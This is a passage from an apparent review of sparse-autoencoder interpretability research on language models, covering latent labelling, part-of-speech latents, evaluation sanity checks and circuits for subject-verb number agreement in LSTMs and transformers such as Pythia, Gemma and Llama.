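The simplest way to describe a latent is to read the passages that activate it most. Because large autoencoders have tens of thousands of latents, researchers often have a language model do this. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each of 200 latents, they showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then read the description and 100 test passages, half of which activated the latent, and guessed which ones did. The latent's score is the share of correct guesses.

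The other 50 passages were random, so a description can be too broad and still score well. If a latent responds only to plural animal names, the description "animals" would score well because few random passages contain a singular animal name such as "dog".

A stricter approach is to compare latents with categories linguists have annotated. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, did this with sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. Each concept paired a word with a position, such as "actor" as subject. They measured how often a latent was more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it, so guessing would score 50%. Top-k autoencoders scored 98% on GPT-OSS-20B and 94% on Qwen3-8B, but only 73% on ModernBERT. Autoencoders also given the labels during training scored at least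 97% on all six models in the study. On ModernBERT, the autoencoder without labels reconstructed the activations slightly better than the one with labels, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that latents match linguists' categories.

Zhang and McCoy also built autoencoders by combining a vector for each word with a vector for each position, instead of training them in the usual way. These scored about 95% or more on every model. A latent for "actor" as subject may therefore be a combination of simpler word and position parts rather than a basic feature of the model.

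### LinguaLens

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) matched latents to a much wider range of categories. They took 145 linguistic features from textbooks, 99 for English and 46 for Chinese, from past tense to politeness. For each feature, they created 50 sentences that had it and 50 counterfactual versions in which a minimal edit removed it, such as replacing "is eaten" with "eats". They ran all the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, with an autoencoder on each of its 32 layers.

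A latent counts as "on" in a sentence if its activation reaches a threshold, the latent's median over the whole data set. Jing and colleagues compute two probabilities over the sentence pairs:

sufficiency = P(on with the feature | off without it)

necessity = P(off without the feature | on with it)

They rank latents by the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity. Suppose that in 50 pairs a latent is on only in the original sentence 32 times, only in the counterfactual 6 times, in both 8 times, and in neither 4 times. Its sufficiency is 32/36, or 0.89, its necessity is 32/40, or 0.80, and the harmonic mean is 0.84. They then use GPT-4o to check the ten highest-ranked latents and reject those that do not seem to encode the feature.

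For English, the selected latents' average scores ranged from 0.75 for morphology to 0.82 for syntax. These averages are probably too high, since the researchers chose the latents for their high scores on the same pairs. Some edits also change more than the intended feature. The counterfactual for "I like these books" is the ungrammatical "I like these book", so a latent that responds to correct agreement would look like one that responds to plural nouns.

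Sufficiency and necessity describe how a latent responds to text, not how it affects the output, so Jing and colleagues also intervened. They set latents to 0 (ablation) or 10 (enhancement) while the model generated text, and GPT-4o judged whether the feature had become less or more prominent. The control did the same to random latents from the same layer. These are the success rates in percent:

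| Feature | Enhancement | Random control | Ablation | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

Jing and colleagues report clear causal effects for every feature they tested, but their table supports this mainly for politeness and for enhancing linking verbs. With 50 trials per feature, the ablation difference for past tense amounts to about two texts. They suggest that ablation has little effect because several latents control the same feature and can compensate for the missing one.

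A different weakness of the enhancement results is that they rely on activations far outside the normal range. The past-tense latent is in layer 8, where the selected latents for English morphology reached an average maximum of only 0.35 on natural sentences. Setting one to 10 therefore shows how the direction can affect the output, but not what it does in ordinary text.

### Parts of speech in Llama-3-8B

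In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) counted how many latents together represent each part of speech. They used the GUM treebank, a collection of English texts from many genres in which annotators have given each of 252,284 tokens one of 17 tags. The model was Llama-3-8B, and the autoencoder had 131,072 latents for the residual stream at layer 30, close to the output.

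First, they trained a logistic probe for each part of speech to separate its tokens from all others, using the latents' values as input. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights set most of them to zero. The probe for nouns still used 10,043 latents, and the one for coordinating conjunctions ("and", "or") used 645. The researchers then ranked the latents with positive weights and calculated how many tokens the top k account for. If T is the set of tokens with a given part of speech, then

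coverage(k) = (1/|T|) · (number of tokens in T on which at least one of the top k latents is active)

The size of a category's group is the smallest k that gives at least 95% coverage. The sizes below follow from the counts and percentages that Bondielli and colleagues report. The last two columns come from a separate set of test texts.

| Part of speech | Class | Latents in group | Coverage on test texts | Distinctiveness |
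|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | open | 34 | 94.9% | 0.34 |
| Interjection | open | 38 | 92.4% | 0.09 |
| Verb | open | 52 | 95.2% | 0.30 |
| Proper noun | open | 60 | 97.3% | 0.27 |
| Adverb | open | 72 | 96.0% | 0.22 |
| Adjective | open | 81 | 94.4% | 0.31 |
| Coordinating conjunction | closed | 4 | 97.6% | 0.26 |
| Particle | closed | 8 | 99.3% | 0.32 |
| Determiner | closed | 11 | 97.7% | 0.35 |
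| Numeral | closed | 12 | 99.4% | 0.35 |
| Preposition | closed | 16 | 98.1% | 0.35 |
| Subordinating conjunction | closed | 17 | 97.6% | 0.22 |
| Pronoun | closed | 20 | 97.0% | 0.23 |
| Auxiliary | closed | 28 | 95.2% | 0.30 |

Including the groups for punctuation, symbols and unclassified tokens, there are 498 different latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. Open classes, which readily accept new words, all need more latents than closed ones. Bondielli and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the model represents some classes more abstractly than others. English has so few coordinating conjunctions that a handful of latents, each responding to a single word, could cover them without any latent representing the category.

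The contrast between open and closed classes also depends on the layer. At layer 2, prepositions needed 71 latents and nouns only 12, although the total across categories was similar, at 530.

Coverage alone says little about whether a group is specific to its category, because a latent that was active on every token would cover all 17 categories by itself. Distinctiveness addresses this. Let M(c, c′) be the share of tokens of category c on which at least one latent from the group for c′ is active. Then

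distinctiveness(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, c′), summed over all groups c′

A distinctiveness of 1 means no other group is active on tokens of category c, and 1/17, or about 0.06, means all groups are equally active. The average was 0.27. Dividing a category's coverage by its distinctiveness gives the average number of active groups, which is about three for a noun and ten for an interjection.

Many of these overlaps have a plausible linguistic source. "Drink" can be a noun or a verb, "after" can be a preposition or a subordinating conjunction, and latents for adjectives are often active on the nouns that adjectives modify. Others are less informative. In simple test sentences such as "I see the dog", some latents in the pronoun group responded to whatever token came first. When the researchers put "1." before the sentence, these latents were active on the number instead of "I".

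Bondielli and colleagues also trained probes to choose among all 17 part-of-speech tags, to check whether the latents carry information about parts of speech in general. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse latents | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Sparse latents, with a random label for each word | 0.54 | 0.42 |
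| Full activation at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Initial token vector | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The random labels work like Hewitt and Liang's control task, and they give a selectivity of 34 percentage points. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays only a minor role. The last row makes this doubtful, because a probe on the initial vector, which contains no information about the surrounding words, does just as well as one on the sparse latents. The latents may group words with similar grammar, which would not help a probe predict random labels, without encoding how context changes a word's part of speech. A probe on the full activation at layer 30 scores four points higher than one on the latents, so the latents seem to lose some useful information.

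The selected latents are at least much better than random ones. Replacing half of the 498 with random latents reduced cross-validated accuracy from 0.87 to 0.69, and replacing all of them reduced it to 0.24.

In these results, a category generally needs many latents, and a latent often responds to several categories. Determiners and coordinating conjunctions come close to having one latent each, since a single latent has by far the largest weight in each category's probe, but no latent stands out for adjectives. Llama-3-8B itself could still have a general representation of adjectives, because it could mark them all with one direction that the autoencoder divides among many latents, as in the example with "the". The study covers only one model and one autoencoder, and it did not test whether changing the latents affects the model's predictions.

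### Separating syntax from meaning

An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each token separately, and nothing in its training separates grammar from topic. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why so many latents respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Their design relies on the fact that the topic of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next, while a property such as "plural noun" comes and goes.

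They divide the latents into a high-level group with 20% of the list and a low-level group with the other 80%. The high-level group must rebuild the activation as well as it can alone, and the low-level group helps with what remains. An additional loss encourages the high-level latents to stay similar across neighbouring tokens. Let zᵢ be their values at a token in text i, let zᵢ′ be their values at the token before it, and let s be cosine similarity. For N texts, the loss is

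L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ]

plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 to the token's own neighbour and 0.1 to the other text's token gives a loss of 0.37 for that token. If both similarities are 0.5, it is 0.69. Latents that never change would satisfy the wish for stability, but they would also make different texts look the same, so the loss discourages them.

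The researchers trained such temporal autoencoders on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B and applied them to exam questions from many subjects. In plots of the Pythia results, high-level latents grouped tokens by subject and by question, while low-level latents grouped them by part of speech. The Matryoshka autoencoder, used for comparison, also divides its latents into groups but ignores timing, and it grouped tokens mostly by part of speech. Probes on both models were consistent with the plots. The temporal version did much better than the others on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech.

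The method separates slow features from fast ones, which is not quite the same as separating meaning from syntax. Word meaning changes with every token, but some grammatical information has to last, such as the number of a subject whose verb comes ten words later, or the fact that "what" has not yet been matched to its gap. Parts of speech are among the fastest-changing grammatical properties, so they make the division look cleaner than it may be for syntax as a whole.

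### Sparse against dense probes

If latents are the model's real features, a probe trained on them should do at least as well as one trained on the original activations. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes/no classification tasks in 2025. Bondielli and colleagues report that probes on latents did not consistently beat simple baselines in these tests, and their own part-of-speech scores fit this pattern.

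Bondielli and colleagues reply that they use autoencoders to find out how information is organised, not to get the highest score. A dense probe gives a single weight vector for nouns, while latents divide the category into parts that researchers can inspect one at a time, so the defence is reasonable as long as those parts are real.

Latents do better on some other tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matches mathematical statements in one formal proof language to their equivalents in another, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. Latents beat the dense activations when latents active on few statements received more weight. Without this weighting, they did worse in 15 of 18 comparisons. Random directions with the same weighting did worse than the dense activations on every task, so the learned directions also contributed. The result concerns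 mathematics, but it suggests that latents are most useful when rare features distinguish two texts.

### Known features and partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders recover the right features by using artificial activations whose features were known. Each activation had 100 units and was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so a perfect solution existed. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, while the plain top-k design recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, because the directions they found were almost all among the most frequent.

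When every direction was equally common, the top-k version recovered 99.9% of them, and the others almost none. Real features also depend on each other, unlike the artificial ones, and Korznikov and colleagues expect this to make the task harder. If that is right, an autoencoder could easily find plural number but miss a construction as rare as the parasitic gap, and the missing latent would be no evidence that the model lacks the feature.

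Their second experiment used real activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or allowed each decoder direction to move only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. These are results for the BatchTopK design:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
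|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probes identified properties such as sentiment or language, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related ones, for example making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says people speak there. Automatic descriptions scored 0.88 for the autoencoder that stayed near its random start and 0.90 for the fully trained one, so the scores barely separated the two. Heap and colleagues had found the same problem with description scores when the language model itself was random.

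Korznikov and colleagues describe this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders in general. Their claim that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders is too strong for some of the results. Full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 of their comparisons, better one-latent probes in 21 and better causal editing in 20.

Even in the version that stays near its random start, training can align latents substantially with real features. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction r is almost perpendicular to any given feature direction f. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f therefore has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to r, which is within the limit, and about 0.6 to f. A tighter limit of 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to f to about 0.31. The causal editing score fell only to 0.68 under that limit, which suggests that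 partial alignment does not explain the whole result.

None of these tests measured grammar, and Bondielli and colleagues did not include a partly random autoencoder. Their replacement test used random latents from the same trained autoencoder, so it shows the 498 latents are well chosen, but not that training was needed to produce latents like them.

### Very large activations

Delisle and Tan identified a problem with the activations themselves. In the middle layers of many language models, a few units take extremely large values at certain tokens. As a result, between 70 and 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. If w is this direction's share of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

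unexplained share of everything else ≈ (unexplained share overall) / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance, but nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction. They left 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained, and grammatical information could be in the part they reconstructed poorly.

The dominant direction also distorts which latents researchers choose to study. They often rank latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when they set each one to zero. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same data with different random starts and checked whether the 50 most important latents in one run had counterparts in another. In GPT-2, an average of 47 had none, whereas about 27 of 50 latents picked at random would lack one.

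This happens because one direction has many possible decompositions. A single latent pointing along (1, 0) can represent it with the value 1. Two latents pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with the value 0.625, give the same sum because their second coordinates cancel. The top-k objective scores both solutions equally as long as the number of active latents stays within the budget, so each run learns a different combination. Setting one of the two latents to zero leaves (0.5, ±0.375), which introduces an error in a second direction and makes the latent look important. A penalty on the size of the latents favours the first solution, whose value is 1, over the second, whose values add up to 1.25. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top latents with a counterpart from 6% to 95%.

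Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top latents with a counterpart in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. An alternative that takes less compute keeps the existing autoencoder and excludes latents that lie partly along the dominant direction from the ranking. Neither remedy made the whole list reproducible, since only 44 to 68% of all latents had a counterpart in another run. Retraining Bondielli and colleagues' autoencoder would therefore probably change many of the 498 latents, though not necessarily how many each part of speech needs.

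The last test applied the rankings to subject-verb agreement. From the 50 most important latents, the researchers selected five and copied their values from a sentence whose subject had a different number. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are", and if copying the values from a sentence where only another noun had changed left the preference alone. These are the success rates in percent:

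| Model | Original ranking | Affected latents excluded | Dominant direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

For Gemma-2-2B, where the direction is less dominant, the rate was 64 to 65% with every method. Correcting the ranking clearly helped in Pythia, but most edits still failed in GPT-2 and Qwen. The ranking measures importance for predicting text in general, so the latents that encode a subject's number may not be among the top 50. The average accuracy of probes on latents changed by less than one percentage point in every model, so a standard probing benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

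## How grammatical number passes from subject to verb

For subject-verb agreement, researchers have combined these methods to follow one feature from the noun that carries it to the verb that depends on it. In "The men in the park", as in "The keys to the cabinet", the subject's number has to reach the last noun, where the model predicts the verb. The process has four steps:

1. The activation at "men" marks the noun as plural. "Men" and "man" are separate tokens with separate initial vectors, so the model has to learn that they differ in the same way as "dogs" and "dog".
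2. An attention head copies this mark to "park".
3. Later components turn the copied mark into a preference for plural verbs.
4. The model compares the final activation with an output vector for each word in its vocabulary, and "are" gets a higher score than "is".

A made-up example shows how the steps combine. Let the mark have the value 1 on a plural noun and 0 on every other word, and let the head give the subject a weight of 0.7 and the second noun a weight of 0.2. Suppose also that the rest of the sentence slightly favours singular verbs, so that

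log [P(are) / P(is)] = 4 × (copied value) − 1

| Beginning | Copied value | Result | Preferred verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The men in the park | 0.7 | 1.8 | "are", 6 to 1 |
| The man in the park | 0 | −1 | "is", 2.7 to 1 |
| The men near the car | 0.7 | 1.8 | "are", 6 to 1 |
| The man near the cars | 0.2 | −0.2 | "is", 1.2 to 1 |

Here the distracting plural "cars" almost changes the verb, while the singular "car" has no effect. We would expect this difference if the model marks plural and leaves singular unmarked, but the evidence only partly supports that assumption.

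### Number units in a recurrent network

The first detailed account of such a mechanism came from a network without attention. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a recurrent network with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. It reads one word at a time, so it has to hold the subject's number in memory until the verb. Each unit has a memory cell C with the update rule

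Cₜ = fₜ·Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·C̃ₜ

The forget gate f sets how much of the old content stays, and the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate C̃ enters. To carry number through "the boys near the car greet", a unit needs an open input gate at "boys", then i near 0 and f near 1 until the verb, so that "car" cannot overwrite the stored value.

The researchers set each unit to zero in turn. Only two units, 776 and 988, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance in the hard sentences. These are the accuracies in percent, where a dash means a drop of less than 10%:

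| Beginning | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |

Unit 776 therefore stores plural and unit 988 singular, and their gates behaved as the task requires. A third unit, 1150, stayed active from the subject to its verb, even when a relative clause with another verb came between them. Its exceptionally strong connections to both number units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. This is good evidence that sentence structure controls the memory, since a rule such as "remember the first noun" would not need a unit that tracks where the subject's verb comes.

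The network still made verbs agree with their subjects in short sentences when any single unit was removed, because other units also encoded number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these, all of which tracked the number of the most recent noun. When the network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units were almost always right, so the short-range units may have caused the errors. That last observation comes from inspecting examples, not from a systematic test.

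### Sparse feature circuits and RelP

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for agreement circuits made of autoencoder latents in Pythia-70M, a transformer with six layers and 70 million parameters. Patching every latent separately would have taken too many runs, so they estimated the effects from gradients. If m is the difference in log probability between the two verb forms and a is a latent's value, then

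effect of patching a ≈ (a in the other sentence − a in this one) × ∂m/∂a

To make the estimate more accurate, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients. They then kept the components with the largest effects and set each of the others to its average value.

Circuits made of autoencoder latents recovered most of the model's preference for the correct verb with fewer than 100 components, whereas circuits made of units needed about 1,500 to recover half. This comparison is biased in favour of the latents for two reasons. The latent circuits could also include error terms, the parts of activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, and each error term is an entire vector. The units also included coordinates of the residual stream, which may not be meaningful individually. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron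 Basis* used units inside the MLPs. Its circuits were as sparse as those made of latents, according to Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*.

Marks and colleagues examined a circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb agrees with "athlete". The circuit had two pathways. In the first, latents detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs in general. In the second, latents that detect the boundary of a phrase or clause help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The circuit for prepositional phrases was largely the same. The researchers limited the circuit to 86 components to keep it readable, but these recovered only 21% of the model's preference between verb forms, so most of the mechanism remained undescribed.

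The gradient estimate can also be badly wrong. Many models use the function GELU(x) = x·Φ(x) in their MLPs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If patching changes x from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1.00, from −0.16 to 0.84. But the slope at −1 is −0.08, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.17. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which holds Φ at its current value of 0.16 and predicts a rise of 0.32. That is too small, but it has the right sign. The method also treats attention weights and rescaling factors as constants.

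On a task about who receives an object, simple gradient estimates for the MLPs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects of real patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. For the agreement circuits in Pythia-70M, RelP matched integrated gradients without its ten steps, and did somewhat better for circuits made of units. Those circuits still needed about 1,500 units to explain half of the behaviour, so poor estimates were not the main reason for their size.

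### The experiment on Pythia-70M

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, returned to Pythia-70M with new autoencoders. They trained these on what each attention and MLP component adds to the residual stream, and on the model's initial word vectors and output vectors. This makes it possible to see which component introduces a mark for number. They used four sets of sentence pairs, adapting three from Marks and colleagues and creating the fourth, with 200 pairs, themselves:

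| Set | Example | The next verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The men in the park | men |
| After a relative clause | The dogs that the cat sees | dogs |
| Inside a relative clause | The lawyers that the minister | minister |
| After a long relative clause | The birds that he's out in the woods looking for | birds |

Measuring only "is" and "are" would confuse number with other properties, such as whether the model expects a form like "is running". The researchers therefore used 367 verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens and which rarely serve as nouns. Their preference score is

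B = N · Σᵥ pᵥ · wᵥ · ln [P(singular form) / P(plural form)]

wᵥ = −1 / ln [P(singular form) + P(plural form)]

The weight wᵥ reduces the influence of improbable verbs, for which Pythia-70M often gives the wrong form a higher probability. For example, after "The dogs that the cat sees", it gives "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and "shoot" 0.00005. This pair contributes only 0.04 to the sum, while a pair with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 would contribute 0.60. The factors pᵥ and N lower the score when an edit changes how likely the verb is in either form, or how likely the model is to produce a verb at all, so an edit cannot score well just by disrupting the sentence.

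There were too many latents to test them all this way, so the researchers first kept those whose activations barely overlapped between singular and plural sentences. They measured the overlap with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(plural value > singular value) − P(plural value < singular value)

for values drawn at random from the two groups. A latent passed if δ was above 0.7 or below −0.7. Without ties, 0.7 means that the plural value is the higher one in 85% of random pairs.

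They then swapped the latent's value between the two sentences of a pair and measured the edit's strength as the fraction of the way B moved towards its value in the other sentence. If B is 2 for the singular sentence and −2 for the plural one, an edit that raises the plural sentence's B to 0 has a strength of 0.5.

### Latents for nouns and latents for verbs

Number on nouns is partly tied to meaning at the start, because some latents respond to plural nouns of nearly every kind and others to plurals with related meanings. Latent 134 of the first MLP marks plural nouns in general. This MLP acts before attention has moved any information between words, so its output depends only on the noun. Latent 108 of the initial word vectors responds mainly to plurals for people and groups of people, such as "children", "farmers" and "companies". Latent 1173 responds mainly to plurals for objects, such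 as "lamps" and "trucks", and latent 365 to plurals related to art, religion and learning.

Latent 429, in the attention output of the fifth layer, promotes plural verbs only when other words stand between subject and verb. In "The men in the park", the model can copy number from "men" to "park" directly or by way of "in", and latent 429 is part of the second route. For a verb inside a relative clause, as in "The lawyers that the minister", the subject "minister" is already the last word, so the model doesn't need to copy its number.

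Latent 966 in the last layer's attention promotes plural verbs. Changing latent 134 on the noun from its plural to its singular value moved latent 966 about 75% of the way to its own singular value, which connects the mark on the noun to the choice of verb. The output vectors contain one latent shared by plural verbs and another shared by singular verbs. The latent for plural verbs also promotes French *sont* and Portuguese *são* ("they are") and Italian *hanno* ("they have"). In every sentence set, a plural subject affected the verb mainly by suppressing the latent for singular verbs, which is active by default.

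When Solinsky and Pakhomov raised the value of latent 961 in the fifth layer's MLP at the end of phrases such as "The dogs that the cat sees", the model consistently shifted towards plural verbs. In unedited text, however, the latent's value followed the number of "cat" instead of "dogs". Editing the latent can therefore change the main verb, but the model doesn't use it to make that verb agree with its subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that the effect of an edit is not enough to establish what a latent does, and that its natural values must also separate the cases it is supposed to distinguish. This requirement is useful for any intervention study and easy to check.

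Gradients were also an unreliable shortcut. For verbs inside relative clauses, a gradient search found latent 134 but missed two other plural latents that had strong effects when the researchers tested them directly. In the larger models, the researchers had to test every latent in the initial word vectors, 16,384 in Gemma-2-2b and 32,768 in Llama-3.1-8b. They did not try RelP, which might have reduced the computation needed for the search.

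The model probably has fewer separate marks than latents. Latents 134 and 829 of the first MLP had nearly identical effects on later components, and latent 966 also had a near-duplicate. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split single features in two.

### Is plural the marked value?

In three of the four sentence sets, Solinsky and Pakhomov found latents for plural nouns but none for singular ones. Removing a plural latent was also usually more effective at making the model choose singular verbs than adding it was at making the model choose plural ones. They infer that number in the model is what linguists call privative, meaning that the model marks plural and treats singular as the default when that mark is absent.

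They repeated the search on the initial word vectors of the two larger models. For each model, the table shows the latent with the strongest effects. The first number in each cell is the strength of the change towards singular verbs, and the second towards plural verbs.

| Model | Latent | Prepositional phrase | After a relative clause | Inside a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 97 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
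| Gemma-2-2b | 533 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 440 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

Gemma fits the pattern, and one edit moved the score past that of the singular sentence. In Llama, the asymmetry is reversed in all three sets, and the weaker latents have nearly equal effects in both directions. Like the other models, Llama has few singular latents. Of all the latents that passed the tests in the three models' initial word vectors, only one, in Llama, was more active for singular nouns.

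Even where the asymmetry in strength appears, it is weaker evidence than it seems. If each latent added its own contribution to B, swapping its value would have the same strength in both directions, whichever number the model marked, so the asymmetry must come from how later components combine the latents. Suppose that a plural noun activates four latents and that the preference for plural verbs is max(0, n − 2), where n is the number of active latents. Removing one latent from a plural noun lowers the preference from 2 to 1, a strength of 0.5, but adding one to a singular noun does nothing. This would happen even if the model also marked singular.

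In Pythia-70M, the strengths of the eight plural latents after a relative clause add up to 3.60 for removal but only 0.79 for addition. This suggests that the model defaults to singular verbs when evidence for plural is incomplete, but it doesn't show that singular nouns lack a mark.

The shortage of singular latents could partly come from the autoencoders. Suppose that 70 of 100 nouns are singular and that each noun needs one latent for its meaning. If every noun also needed a second latent to mark it as singular or plural, the total would be 200 active latents. If the latents for meaning include the direction for singular, only the 30 plural nouns need a second latent to correct it, and the total is 130. An autoencoder with a limit on active latents could therefore encode singular as the default even if the language model did not.

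Yao and colleagues provide a check that doesn't depend on autoencoders. They used RelP and distributed alignment search to find an agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, then reduced it by hand to ten MLP units at the subject, one attention head, and eight MLP units at the last word before the verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with activations from the sentence with the opposite number shifted the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's value. A single direction in the head's output had about as much effect as the whole head.

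They also measured the average activations of these units. The first three units in the table are at the subject, and the last two are at the word before the verb. Layer numbers start at one.

| Layer | Unit | Singular subject | Plural subject | Words that are not nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7988 | −0.12 | 1.80 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 5060 | −0.11 | 3.55 | −0.09 |
| 13 | 1535 | −0.08 | 2.87 | 0.01 |
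| 15 | 1160 | −0.06 | 2.88 | not measured |
| 15 | 4146 | 1.67 | −0.05 | not measured |

All ten units at the subject were active on plural nouns and almost inactive on singular nouns and other words. The search used equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, so it could also have found units for singular. This is better evidence than the patching strengths for a privative code, in which only plural is marked. However, the circuit is only part of the mechanism, and the researchers made several judgements in the final selection.

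However, Yao and colleagues found units for both singular and plural at the word before the verb. Pythia-70M shows the same change. On the word after the subject, it has one latent for singular and one for plural, with opposite effects on latent 429, and its output vectors also have latents for both. The claim that plural is marked therefore holds fairly well for nouns in the Pythia models, but between the noun and the verb, singular and plural are both actively represented. It is unclear how far this applies to larger models, because the asymmetry is reversed in Llama.

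The recurrent network also defaults to singular, although it has a unit for each number. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, divided each of its predictions into contributions from the words and from the network's fixed parameters. They found that its plural verbs depended strongly on the subject noun while its singular verbs did not, and concluded that the preference for singular is built into the parameters. The transformers in Yao and colleagues' study showed a similar bias early in training: at steps 256 and 512, they preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. That test used only forms of "be" and "have", so the bias may partly reflect how common "is", "was" and "has" are.

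### Errors caused by distracting nouns

If plural is marked and singular is not, a plural distractor should cause more errors than a singular one. The recurrent network's errors mostly fit this prediction. It got the verb's number right 87.2% of the time after phrases like "the boy near the cars" and 92.0% after phrases like "the boys near the car". With an adverb before the verb, the figures were 91.2% and 99.2%.

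Lakretz and colleagues instead propose that the network falls back on word frequency, which would favor plural verbs because they usually look like the infinitive and are therefore more frequent. Jumelet and colleagues found that the same network defaults to the singular, which counts against this explanation. Neither account explains the network's worst result, 68.9% for sentences such as "the boys near Pat", where the distractor is singular.

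In Pythia-70M, the distracting noun can also come first. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular, but the plural "lawyers" interferes. The singular "lawyer" interferes less in "The lawyer that the ministers". Solinsky and Pakhomov traced much of the interference to latent 429. When the main subject is plural, the model copies this latent onto every word of the relative clause, apparently so that the number is available wherever the main verb appears. The latent is then also present at "minister", where it competes with the number of the nearer noun. Removing it from that word strengthened the preference for singular verbs and eliminated much of the interference.

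Both networks can represent the correct number and still predict the wrong verb form. In the recurrent network, the long-range units usually held the right value while the short-range units took the number of the last noun. Pythia-70M had the number of "minister" at the right position, but an additional plural signal from "lawyers" conflicted with it. The errors seem to come more from conflicting number signals than from losing the correct one.

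Pythia-1B may have the same weakness. It got 99.0% of Yao and colleagues' test pairs right at step 2,000 but 94.8% at the end of training, and the remaining errors involved distractors of the opposite number. Meanwhile, the main attention head began to take number from the preposition as well as from the subject. By the end, the effect through the preposition was about half the effect through the subject (0.18 against 0.38). This resembles the indirect route in Pythia-70M, but nobody has tested whether it causes the errors.

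The least understood step is how attention selects the right noun. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected the vectors that determine attention weights to share a feature meaning roughly "subject of this verb". They took a head that carried much of the number signal and removed 1,024 latents, one at a time, from its vector at the last word. About 11.0% of these removals cut the connection between noun and verb by more than half, compared with 11.6% when they removed random directions, so the autoencoder had found nothing specific to subjects. Pythia-70M still has no known counterpart to the recurrent network's unit 1150, which tracked the link between a subject and its verb.

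## Questions and other constructions with a displaced phrase

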